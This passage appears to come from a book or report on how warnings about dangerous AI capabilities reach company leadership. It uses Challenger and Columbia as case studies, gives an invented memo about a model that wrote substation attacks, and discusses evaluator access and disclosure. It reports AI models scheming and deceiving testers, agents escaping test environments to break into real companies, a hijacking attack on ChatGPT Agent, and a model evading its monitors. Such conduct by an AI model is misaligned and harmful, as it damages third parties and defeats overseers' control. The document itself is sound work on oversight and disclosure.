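Suppose that a real capability would bring a 0.5 per cent chance of an attack causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million. A one-week pause costs $50 million, so it is worth it if the probability that the capability is real is above 10 per cent. A five-week pause costs $250 million, so the probability must be above 50 per cent. With the figures from the last example, suspicion alone (5 per cent) would justify neither pause. One positive test (30 per cent) would justify the one-week pause,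 and a second independent positive test (77 per cent) would justify the five-week pause. An engineer with one positive result should ask for a one-week pause and use it to run the second test.

The rule holds only if the delay prevents the whole loss. If a week's pause would prevent only half of it, the required probability doubles to 20 per cent. A bigger problem is that nobody knows *L*. If the chance of an attack is 5 per cent instead of 0.5, the expected loss is $5 billion, and the rule justifies a week's pause at any probability above 1 per cent, which is below the prior. Anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify stopping almost anything, and executives know this. The calculation is still useful because it makes people say which number they disagree about. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004), a paper published by the US National Academies, offers a fuller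 framework for choosing when a warning system should respond.

### The night before Challenger

NASA's managers demanded far more than this rule would have required. Each joint in Challenger's boosters had two rubber O-rings to hold back the hot gas inside. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. The forecast temperature for the launch was 26 to 29°F (around −3 to −2°C). The coldest earlier launch was in January 1985. The engineers had calculated that the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) during that launch, and gas had got past the first ring in two of the joints.

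The engineers faxed their charts, some of them handwritten, to NASA for a second, longer telephone conference that evening. They ended by recommending against a launch below 53°F. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight when the rings were at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for a delay, replied that the leak at 53°F had been much worse and had turned the grease black as coal. When asked to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't. NASA officials later said they had not accepted the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

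George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers left the line to confer. Jerry Mason, the most senior, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour they came back and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart the next morning, 73 seconds into its flight, and its crew of seven died.

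Lund testified that he realised only days later how the argument had changed. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." But another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, thought the discussion was very much like an ordinary readiness review. If Lund was right, the engineers had an impossible task. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, since five of them held.

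NASA also wanted quantitative evidence. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, it had analysed some subsystems quantitatively, but its risk assessments for the shuttle as a whole were all qualitative. Boisjoly could have asked what probability of losing the crew NASA would accept, and how it knew that the risk of launching at 29°F was lower.

Allan McDonald, another Thiokol manager, made an argument that I think was better than the engineers' main one. He understood that the booster was qualified only down to 40°F (4°C). Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA, complained that the engineers' proposed 53°F limit would create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, but the 40°F limit already existed. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought that reading was asinine because so much fuel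 would hardly cool in a few hours. He might have lost this argument too, but NASA would have had to explain why it could launch outside an existing limit, whereas the engineers had to justify a limit they had just proposed.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, complained that the engineers' 13 charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier launches and left out the flights without damage. No chart plotted damage against temperature. He drew one that did, and claimed that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing it.

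The flights without damage matter a great deal, because the pattern is hard to see without them. The Presidential Commission published one plot of only the flights with damaged or overheated rings, and another of all the flights. In the first, the damage is scattered across warm and cold days. The pattern is obvious in the second, where all four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damage, compared with three of the other 19 in the data.

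In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used those 23 launches to estimate the danger. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, the launch temperature they used, and at about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F (16°C). The first estimate is rough because it extends the pattern 22 degrees below the coldest launch in the records. Still, on these figures waiting would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. Under the rule above, a delay would have been justified if it did no more than 11 per cent of the harm of losing a shuttle and seven lives.

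The reply to Tufte by Robison, Boisjoly and two co-authors (2002) shows how unfair hindsight can be. They say the engineers could not have drawn his chart because they did not have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for them in September 1985, along with other data that might explain the leaks, and received none of it. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough anyway. At the January 1985 launch, the air was 64°F while the rings were at a calculated 53°F, and Tufte's chart mixes air and ring temperatures. They also say his vertical axis is wrong because it scores all kinds of damage, whereas the engineers were worried about gas getting past a ring that had failed to seal.

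They also say Tufte misunderstood the engineers' argument, which was that nobody should fly so far outside past experience while the cause of the leaks was unknown. The engineers did not claim to have proved that cold was the cause. Their evidence was mixed. In a laboratory test, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But the rings had held in four rockets fired on the ground with their rings at 47 to 50°F.

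Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, so his paper is hardly neutral. But its main factual point still damages Tufte's accusation of incompetence, which depends on the engineers having had data they lacked. The paper concedes that the presentation had flaws. Thiokol's engineers could have improved it without new data by telling NASA on the first chart that they had asked for the launch temperatures four months earlier and were still waiting. A reader who knows this can see that the gap in the evidence is a reason to wait, rather than a weakness in the case for waiting.

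Even a clear chart might not have mattered, because the people with the final say never saw any charts. At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy rang Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to discuss the weather at sea where ships were to recover the boosters. He did not mention the argument that had just ended, because he considered it settled at his own level. William Lucas, the head of Mulloy's NASA centre, heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed. The commission concluded that the decision-makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. That judgement is hard to test, since officials had an incentive to say afterwards that they would have listened. But Mulloy could have told Aldrich in one sentence that Thiokol recommended launching and its engineers objected.

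### The Columbia slide

NASA had a similar failure 17 years later. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. A manager recorded the possible damage in a log the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now. Engineers from Boeing then assessed whether the shuttle could return safely and presented their results on slides.

The accident board later criticised a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager would take this to mean that the tests had overestimated the damage to the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. The last lines, in the lowest level of bullet points, gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches. The pieces in the tests had been 3 cubic inches, so the real piece was 640 times as large.

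Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas entered through a hole in the wing. The board concluded, in findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now, that the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the effect of the impact. The engineers had also wanted photographs of the wing from orbit, but it was difficult to show that the photographs were essential without having them. Managers cancelled the request, partly because nobody had shown this.

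The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected to NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. Its wider criticism, in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), was that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support". Switching to papers would not have been enough, because an author can bury a figure on page nine of a paper just as easily. The real problem with this slide was its title, and "Our tests do not cover a piece of foam this large" would have fitted in the same space.

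An AI company could easily repeat the mistake. A page could have the reassuring title "Model below High threshold in cyber evaluations" and mention only in its last line that the model had ten minutes for each task, when an attacker would have weeks. Delaney and colleagues propose rules for companies' official risk reports that would help. A report should include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, bounds on its uncertainty, and the reasons for leaving out any evidence a reader would expect. A technical annex should contain the full method, including the instructions the testers gave the model. An employee who follows the same rules in a warning is harder to dismiss as an alarmist.

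### Getting top management's attention

In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford treat the problem as competition for executives' attention. Executives can deal with only a few of the issues their staff know about, so employees, especially middle managers, try to influence which issues executives notice and how they understand them. Dutton and Ashford call this "issue selling". Sellers have to decide how to package an issue, such as how to frame it or whether to combine it with others. They also have to decide whether to raise it alone or with colleagues, privately or publicly, and formally or informally. Each choice can affect the seller's reputation as well as what happens to the issue.

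The paper is theoretical and concerns ordinary business issues, so an engineer can't determine from it which choice works best for a dangerous model. But its account of packaging helps explain why the question about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review in Ilya Sutskever's memo got so little scrutiny, since it appeared among complaints about Sam Altman's character. Combining issues can draw attention to the smaller one, but readers may then accept or reject them together.

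"Selling" a warning also risks exaggerating it. An employee who learns that executives respond to drama may leave out her doubts, and executives will remember an exaggerated warning when they read her next one. Having a colleague sign the warning is a safer way to gain attention. If the colleague has checked the finding, the second signature suggests that it has withstood at least one challenge.

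Another way is to show the executive a demonstration. The writer Amy Shira Teitel describes how, after the Challenger accident, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp and put it in ice water. When he took it out, it kept its squashed shape. Thiokol's laboratory had measured the same loss of springiness almost a year before the launch. Anyone could understand Feynman's demonstration in seconds, but the laboratory result meant little to someone who did not know how quickly the joint opened.

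Feynman's demonstration showed only that cold rubber is slow to recover, not how likely a joint was to fail at 29°F. It also worked the first time, which a demonstration with an AI model may not. If the true success rate is 30 per cent, three live attempts will all fail about a third of the time, and a director who has watched three failures will probably trust them more than any number of logs. The engineer should state the expected rate and agree on the number of attempts beforehand, or let a sceptic choose which of ten recorded runs to watch.

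She should also let someone else set the task, since people reasonably suspect a demonstration in which the presenter chose everything. A short written report is better as the main document for deciding whether to pause, because directors can study it, compare it with other reports and keep it. The demonstration is most useful for a reader who does not believe the written result.

### Proof without a recipe

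Some evidence is dangerous in itself. If a model has designed a method for making a toxin, a memo that includes the method gives it to everyone who can open the file. But if the memo is too vague, the director has to take the engineer's word for the finding. Company rules may partly settle how much detail to include. For example, Anthropic asks staff to keep technical secrets out of their reports.

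The engineer can put the hazardous material in a separate annex, leave it in a restricted part of the company's own systems and tell the director which people can open it. Copying it to a private device would add a risk of theft and could break company rules. She can also record a hash of the logs, a short code calculated from their contents. If anyone later alters the logs, the code will no longer match. Anthropic says it will note each redaction in its public Risk Reports and try to give a brief reason. The engineer can do the same in her memo, so that the director knows what is missing and doesn't mistake the omission for a lack of evidence.

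Most directors would gain nothing from reading the annex because they lack the training in biology to tell a working method from plausible nonsense. The director can instead choose an expert who had no part in the project and ask for written answers on whether the model produced a method that would probably work, whether a novice could have found it with a search engine, and whether a person supplied any important step. The director receives the answers without ever seeing the method. Because the director has to rely on the expert's judgment, the project's managers should have no say in who is chosen.

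The director can verify a cyberattack capability without reading any code. A member of the security team puts a random word in a protected file on an isolated copy of the target system. The model then has to break in and retrieve the word. If it does, the director knows that the attack works.

Delaney and colleagues also recommend that a company consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the report. Many companies let AI models search their documents. A memo that explains how investigators caught a model evading its monitors should be stored where neither that model nor any other model doing the company's research can open it.

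### A model memo

The memo below concerns the substation example, and its company, results and costs are invented. It begins with the decision, which Thiokol's engineers left until their last charts, and separates the engineer's findings about the model from those about the company's reporting.

> To: Head of safety
> Copy: Chair of the board's safety committee
> Date: Wednesday 4 March
> Subject: Unreleased model wrote working attacks on substation software
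>
> Please decide by noon on Friday to suspend all use of Model K for one week while a team from outside the project retests it. The project plans to connect the model to the internet that afternoon. On 2 and 3 March I gave it a copy of control software for electrical substations and asked it to break in. In 3 of 10 runs it found a flaw that we had not known about and wrote an attack that worked. It had a code editor, no internet access and no help from me, and its refusal training was off. Our public model failed all 10 runs of the same test. I am confident that the capability is real. A colleague on another team ran one of the attacks against a fresh copy, and it worked. The success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent (95 per cent interval). I have no evidence that the model would do this unasked. I believe this meets our High threshold for cybersecurity. It would be Critical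 if the model could do the same to many well-defended critical systems, but I have tested only one. The model may have seen the flaw during training, though I found no public mention of it. I asked for access to search the training data on Tuesday and have had no reply. A real substation may also have defences that my copy lacks. The project lead estimates that a week's pause would cost $50 million. I cannot put a reliable figure on the damage from a real attack, but a long blackout in one large city could cost far more. The advisory group's summary, dated 3 March, calls this "an isolated result, probably an artefact". I do not know who wrote that or which runs they had seen. Please have someone outside the project find out, but do not delay the decision for the answer. The full logs are in the security team's restricted store, and the team has recorded their hash. I have left the flaw and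 the attack code out of this memo, but the head of security can show both to a reviewer of your choice. Please confirm that you have received this. I can meet either of you at any time before Friday noon.

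## How outsiders reach the company's leadership

People outside an AI company can also discover that one of its models is dangerous, but they lack an employee's direct access to its leaders and internal logs. An evaluator invited by the company may have studied the model closely, but has usually signed a confidentiality agreement. An independent researcher has not signed one, but can usually test only the products the company sells. A business whose systems an AI agent has broken into has its own records and can sue, but it may not know whose agent it was.

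### Evaluators who work with the company's consent

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive the people who run them, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found such high rates of scheming and deception that it advised against deploying the snapshot, either publicly or inside the company. Apollo gave this advice while Anthropic could still change the model, and Anthropic released a later version. But Apollo could only advise, and the public learned of its advice because Anthropic chose to publish it in May 2025 in the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release).

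An evaluator can also decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Scheming research*, its log of assessments. The company then has no opinion from the evaluator to show its board, and a director who notices this can ask why.

Government testers also depend on the company's consent. OpenAI's agreements with two of them, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had reported the flaws without trying this attack, OpenAI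 could reasonably have given the report a low priority.

Whom else an evaluator may tell depends on their contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes several of these contracts. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI approves their publications after checking them for confidentiality and accuracy. In one excerpt, OpenAI's confidential information includes anything an evaluator discovers by using a model that is still not public on the proposed publication date. Another excerpt exempts academic work on generally available models and ends confidentiality after two years for most other information, but not for trade secrets. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI similarly said that evaluators could publish freely about a released model they had tested on their own, but needed approval to publish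 results from before the release.

These terms suit a model that is about to be released. If OpenAI keeps the model inside the company, a finding about it could stay confidential for two years, or for as long as it counts as a trade secret.

An evaluator who reports a finding to one of OpenAI's directors is arguably not disclosing it to an outsider. But Nathan Labenz lost his place in the GPT-4 testing programme after he went to the board, so an evaluator would do better to have the contract name a director who can receive urgent findings.

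Even evaluators who are free to publish may hold back. METR gave the participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. But METR acknowledges that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected the project's design and how hard it resisted redactions, and in some cases led it not to make an unflattering claim. Admitting this makes METR more believable, but readers still cannot tell what is missing.

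Poor access can also weaken a warning before anyone edits it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. An executive can then dismiss a worrying result by pointing out what the evaluator did not see, even though the company decided what the evaluator could see.

### Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports

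Anthropic promises more freedom to the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it will redact a reviewer's copy only to obey the law or maintain its legal rights, though it may divide the report among several reviewers. It will ask for a public review within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there.

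Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The substation attack would not by itself require a review.

Anthropic has gone further than this minimum. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its review with an appendix on the process. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

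Outside review may come too late to affect a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of when the directors do. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board considers the report. Outside comments that arrive early go to the two executives, whose stated duty to forward criticism to the board covers only internal criticism. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, according to its *Updates*. This was at least seven weeks after the report, though Anthropic may have had METR's comments sooner.

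Reviewers also start from a report that the company wrote. If a team has kept its model out of that report, the reviewers need another way to learn that the model exists.

### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside the company for months is more likely to discover such a model. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access".

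Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

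In November, OpenAI announced Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi quotes the published terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works.

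| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a company veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
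| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

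If the substation engineer worked at OpenAI, she might want to tell one of Apollo's evaluators about Model K. Unless OpenAI has already approved her as a contact, the evaluator must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

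The confirmation rule keeps rumours out of Apollo's reports, though an evaluator can still use a tip to decide where to look. But an employee can't use this route to bypass a manager confidentially, and the danger is greatest if Apollo's contact at OpenAI is close to the hidden project. At Anthropic, she could speak to METR as she would to a colleague. METR would have strong rights to publish, but a published report could take weeks and she needs a decision by Friday.

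Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what employees were worried about. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some evaluators speak to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement supports the objection. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

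Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, wrote that evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there. He is in dispute with the company, but the published terms do give evaluators less access than an employee has.

Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A consultant who finds something alarming at Anthropic may worry that reporting it would endanger the joint business as well as the evaluation contract.

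### Researchers without an agreement

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had used an Anthropic model to help find a way into its systems. The flaw could have let them read employees' Slack messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

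In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw in ChatGPT that exposed a user's entire chat history on a device an attacker had already compromised. The foundation used OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report flaws, but the report stalled there. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, then contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who got the report to the right engineers. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

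Both stories come from a New York Times article carried by DT Next. The Times is suing OpenAI. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. The Times saw copies of Stuckey's messages, so the Hacktron exchange is well documented, but the account of the stalled bounty report comes mainly from Wardle. Two cases are also weak evidence of how OpenAI handles most reports.

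These were software flaws, which are easier to report than dangerous capabilities. An engineer can reproduce a flaw, find the faulty code and change it, but a capability may appear in only some runs, and nobody can simply delete it from a model. The staff who sort bug reports might not know whether to send a report about a model that designs toxins to security, to the safety team or to nobody. An outsider reporting a capability should therefore name the capability threshold it seems to meet and ask for the safety lead as well as the security team.

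Personal contacts are also valuable for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. Wardle knew whom to call, but a biologist who happens to find that a chatbot gives working advice on making a pathogen probably does not. A letter to Altman might not help much, since employees told the Times that he was not closely involved in security and that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the daily decisions.

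Hacktron's experience also shows that a company may respond to researchers' methods before it deals with their finding. A researcher who has to defeat a model's safeguards to reveal a capability may get the same reaction or lose their account. They should stop once they have proved the point, record each step and avoid opening other people's data.

### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers typically handle flaws in other people's software through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maker gets an agreed time to fix it, and the finder then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The deadline gives an outsider leverage, because the maker knows the flaw will become public whether or not it is fixed.

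*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending this practice to AI. It calls for standard reports of AI flaws, so that a company can compare reports and reproduce the flaws, and for disclosure programmes that cover much more than software security. It also proposes a centre to coordinate reports that concern several companies, since a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. The centre would give a biologist with no industry contacts somewhere to send her finding.

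They also call for legal safe harbours, which are promises not to take action against people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, likewise argue that clear safe harbours could help outside evaluators reveal more than developers disclose. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover outside researchers.

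None of this gives a researcher access to a model that a company keeps private. Coordinated disclosure can alert the company to an overlooked capability of a public model, which might lead its staff to check a stronger internal version. It does not help when outsiders do not suspect that a model exists.

### Gemini and Irregular

Sometimes outsiders learn about an unreleased model because it breaks into their systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its platform before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had signed no confidentiality agreement covering the attack and had a strong case for speaking to OpenAI's leadership, but it did not yet know that it needed to.

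A testing partner knows which model it ran, but it may be to blame for what went wrong. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, was evaluating Google's Gemini in May 2026. Irregular had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the fictional company Gemini was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's network. In two other runs, it found login details in public online repositories and used them to enter two more companies, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

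Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* reports that Irregular said it notified all the relevant AI companies in late July. This was seven to 13 weeks after the break-ins and, according to Gulf News, after the reports about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Google told the three companies and federal authorities but decided against a public announcement. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google's reason was that the break-ins had not harmed the companies. Google also did not count the break-ins as misalignment, because the model had stopped once it identified the systems as real.

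The incidents became public on about 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them and Google confirmed the newspaper's account. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* dates the confirmation to a Friday. By then, Google had known about the incidents for seven or eight weeks.

The press reports do not establish when Irregular first noticed the break-ins, so it may have told Google at once or waited for weeks. They also do not establish whether Google could have seen the break-ins in its own records, when the three companies found out, or which Google executives heard in July, so "Google knew" could mean that the chief executive knew or that one security team did.

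Irregular had reasons both to report the break-ins and to stay quiet. Reporting them meant admitting its own mistake to an important customer. But three other customers also used its tests, and one of them might have discovered the fault first. An AI company could reduce this conflict by requiring its testing partners to report any contact with real systems within a day, to a named executive as well as to the team that ordered the test. Google says it has worked with Irregular to change the testing process.

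### A private deadline or immediate publication

An outsider who sets a private deadline gives the company a chance to act before attackers learn of the danger. But an attacker may discover it in the meantime, and the people at risk cannot protect themselves. If somebody inside the company is hiding the model, the deadline also gives them time to destroy evidence. Immediate publication makes a finding very hard for senior leadership to miss, but it also informs attackers, and the outsider cannot take the finding back if it is wrong.

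Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers have a 0.2 per cent chance each day of discovering and using a secret method for making a public model write cyberattacks. Publishing the method would raise that chance to 5 per cent a day. If the company needs 90 days to fix the problem privately, the chance of an attack before the fix is about 16 per cent. Publishing at once is safer only if it makes the company fix the problem within three days, by which time the chance of an attack is 14 per cent. That chance rises to 19 per cent by the fourth day and 79 per cent after a month.

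Whether a company can act within three days depends on how people access the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off or restrict who may use it long before it knows how to remove the capability. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone may have a copy, and the company cannot recall those copies however long the deadline. The researcher might still delay publishing the finding to give other defenders time to prepare. Companies that make DNA to order, for instance, could use a few weeks' notice to improve their checks on customers.

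When there is no quick fix, a 90-day deadline may only postpone the period of greatest risk, because attackers will learn of the capability on day 91 and the model will still have it. The researcher should set the deadline for something the company can do soon, such as restricting access by Friday. If the company refuses, the researcher can publish that the model has the capability but withhold the method. Even this gives attackers a hint, but it also lets customers, journalists and directors ask about the capability.

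Outsiders would need to report the substation finding both to the AI company, which has to decide what to do about a model that can write such attacks, and to the maker of the control software, which has to fix the flaw the model found. Reporting it to the software maker is an ordinary case of coordinated disclosure, except that electricity companies may take many months to install an update. Restricting the model would not protect them from someone else who found the same flaw.

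Victims of a break-in should be told immediately, regardless of the timetable for publication. In the Gemini case, two of the companies had login details in public repositories. Until the companies changed those details, anyone else who searched for them could have got in the same way.

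## How leaders deflect or deny a warning

A well-supported warning can reach the right person and still change nothing. Suppose the head of safety reads an engineer's memo about Model K, an unreleased model that wrote working attacks on substation software, and still lets the project connect it to the internet on Friday. The reply to the engineer could take at least seven forms, which differ in how much of the engineer's claim they accept.

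| Reply | What it does to her claim |
|---|---|
| "The test was flawed." | Denies that she has shown the capability |
| "A real substation has other defences." | Accepts the capability but not the harm |
| "That isn't what we mean by High." | Accepts the result but denies that the company's rule covers it |
| "We can't lose a week, and our competitors won't stop." | May accept the danger, but puts the cost of delay above it |
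| "I've seen this and decided to go ahead." | Ends the discussion without saying which part is wrong |
| "We're looking into it." | Neither accepts nor rejects it |
| "She has always been against this project." | Leaves it unanswered and turns to her instead |

An honest or an evasive executive could give any of these replies. The engineer can't tell what the executive is thinking, but she can usually tell whether the reply contains something another person could check.

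### Disputing the test or the harm

Tests of AI models often go wrong, so an executive who doubts a single positive result may well be right. An executive who objects fairly names a possible fault and has someone check for it. For example, the model may have found the answer in a folder it could read, which a colleague can check in an afternoon. Saying only that "these tests are unreliable" is not much use, because the objection applies equally to the tests the company relies on to show that its models are safe. The engineer can ask what result would change the executive's mind. If a second test gives that result and the executive raises a new objection, doubts about the test were probably never the real reason for dismissing the warning.

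An executive who accepts the result may still think the harm would be small. OpenAI's on-call staff did something similar on 27 June 2026, when they let the test continue. According to Axios, OpenAI later conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This concession is weaker than it seems because it leaves open whether the staff should have known better at the time.

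Anyone who judges that something is not serious should also state what would reopen that judgement. If the responders had written "no need to stop unless the agents have also reached the internet", any reader could have checked that condition against what another team had already seen in May.

### Disputing the threshold

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, critics asked whether its models had crossed the company's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the Preparedness Framework suggested the same. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models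 met the standard, a spokesperson did not answer the question, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a thorough review and a technical report.

Under the framework, a model can reach Critical in two ways. The first involves zero-day flaws "of all severity levels". Johnson conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough, since the wording could require an attack that takes deep control of a computer's operating system. But a model also reaches Critical, regardless of severity levels, if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. To show that the model did not meet this definition, OpenAI would have had to argue that Hugging Face was not well defended or that the agents' strategy was not new. Either argument might have been right, but the company made neither to Nolan.

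Leaders can reasonably disagree with their staff about what a vague threshold means. A fair answer interprets the threshold in a way that could count against the company in a later case. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of omitting required safeguards against misaligned behaviour (a model working against its developers' intentions) for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave a fair answer of this kind, saying that its framework required those safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods), which the model had not shown.

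That reading may have been convenient, but outsiders could hold the company to it. By July, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI's own reading now seemed to require the safeguards, and Johnson asked where they were.

OpenAI's actions went further than its words. On 25 July, the day Nolan's article appeared, it stopped all training and use of the unreleased model, which is roughly what a Critical classification would have required. A company can halt work voluntarily without admitting that a model has crossed a threshold, but management can then end the halt whenever it likes, whereas the framework requires a halt at Critical to last until adequate safeguards have been specified.

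By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated back to 2023, and that models were now approaching or reaching the levels it described. OpenAI denied that its new measures were simply a reaction to the breach. Revising rules that old is reasonable, but a company should first judge the model that raised the question under the existing rules and publish the result. Otherwise, if the company later says the model is below the threshold, nobody can tell whether that is only because the threshold changed.

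### The schedule and the competition

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives with concerns about how the company monitored its newest models during tests. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to the New York Times article carried by DT Next. The two employees say OpenAI added no security measures. They also say that staff raised similar concerns for months, including about weaknesses in the software used to manage day-to-day safety, and that executives dismissed them or acted too slowly.

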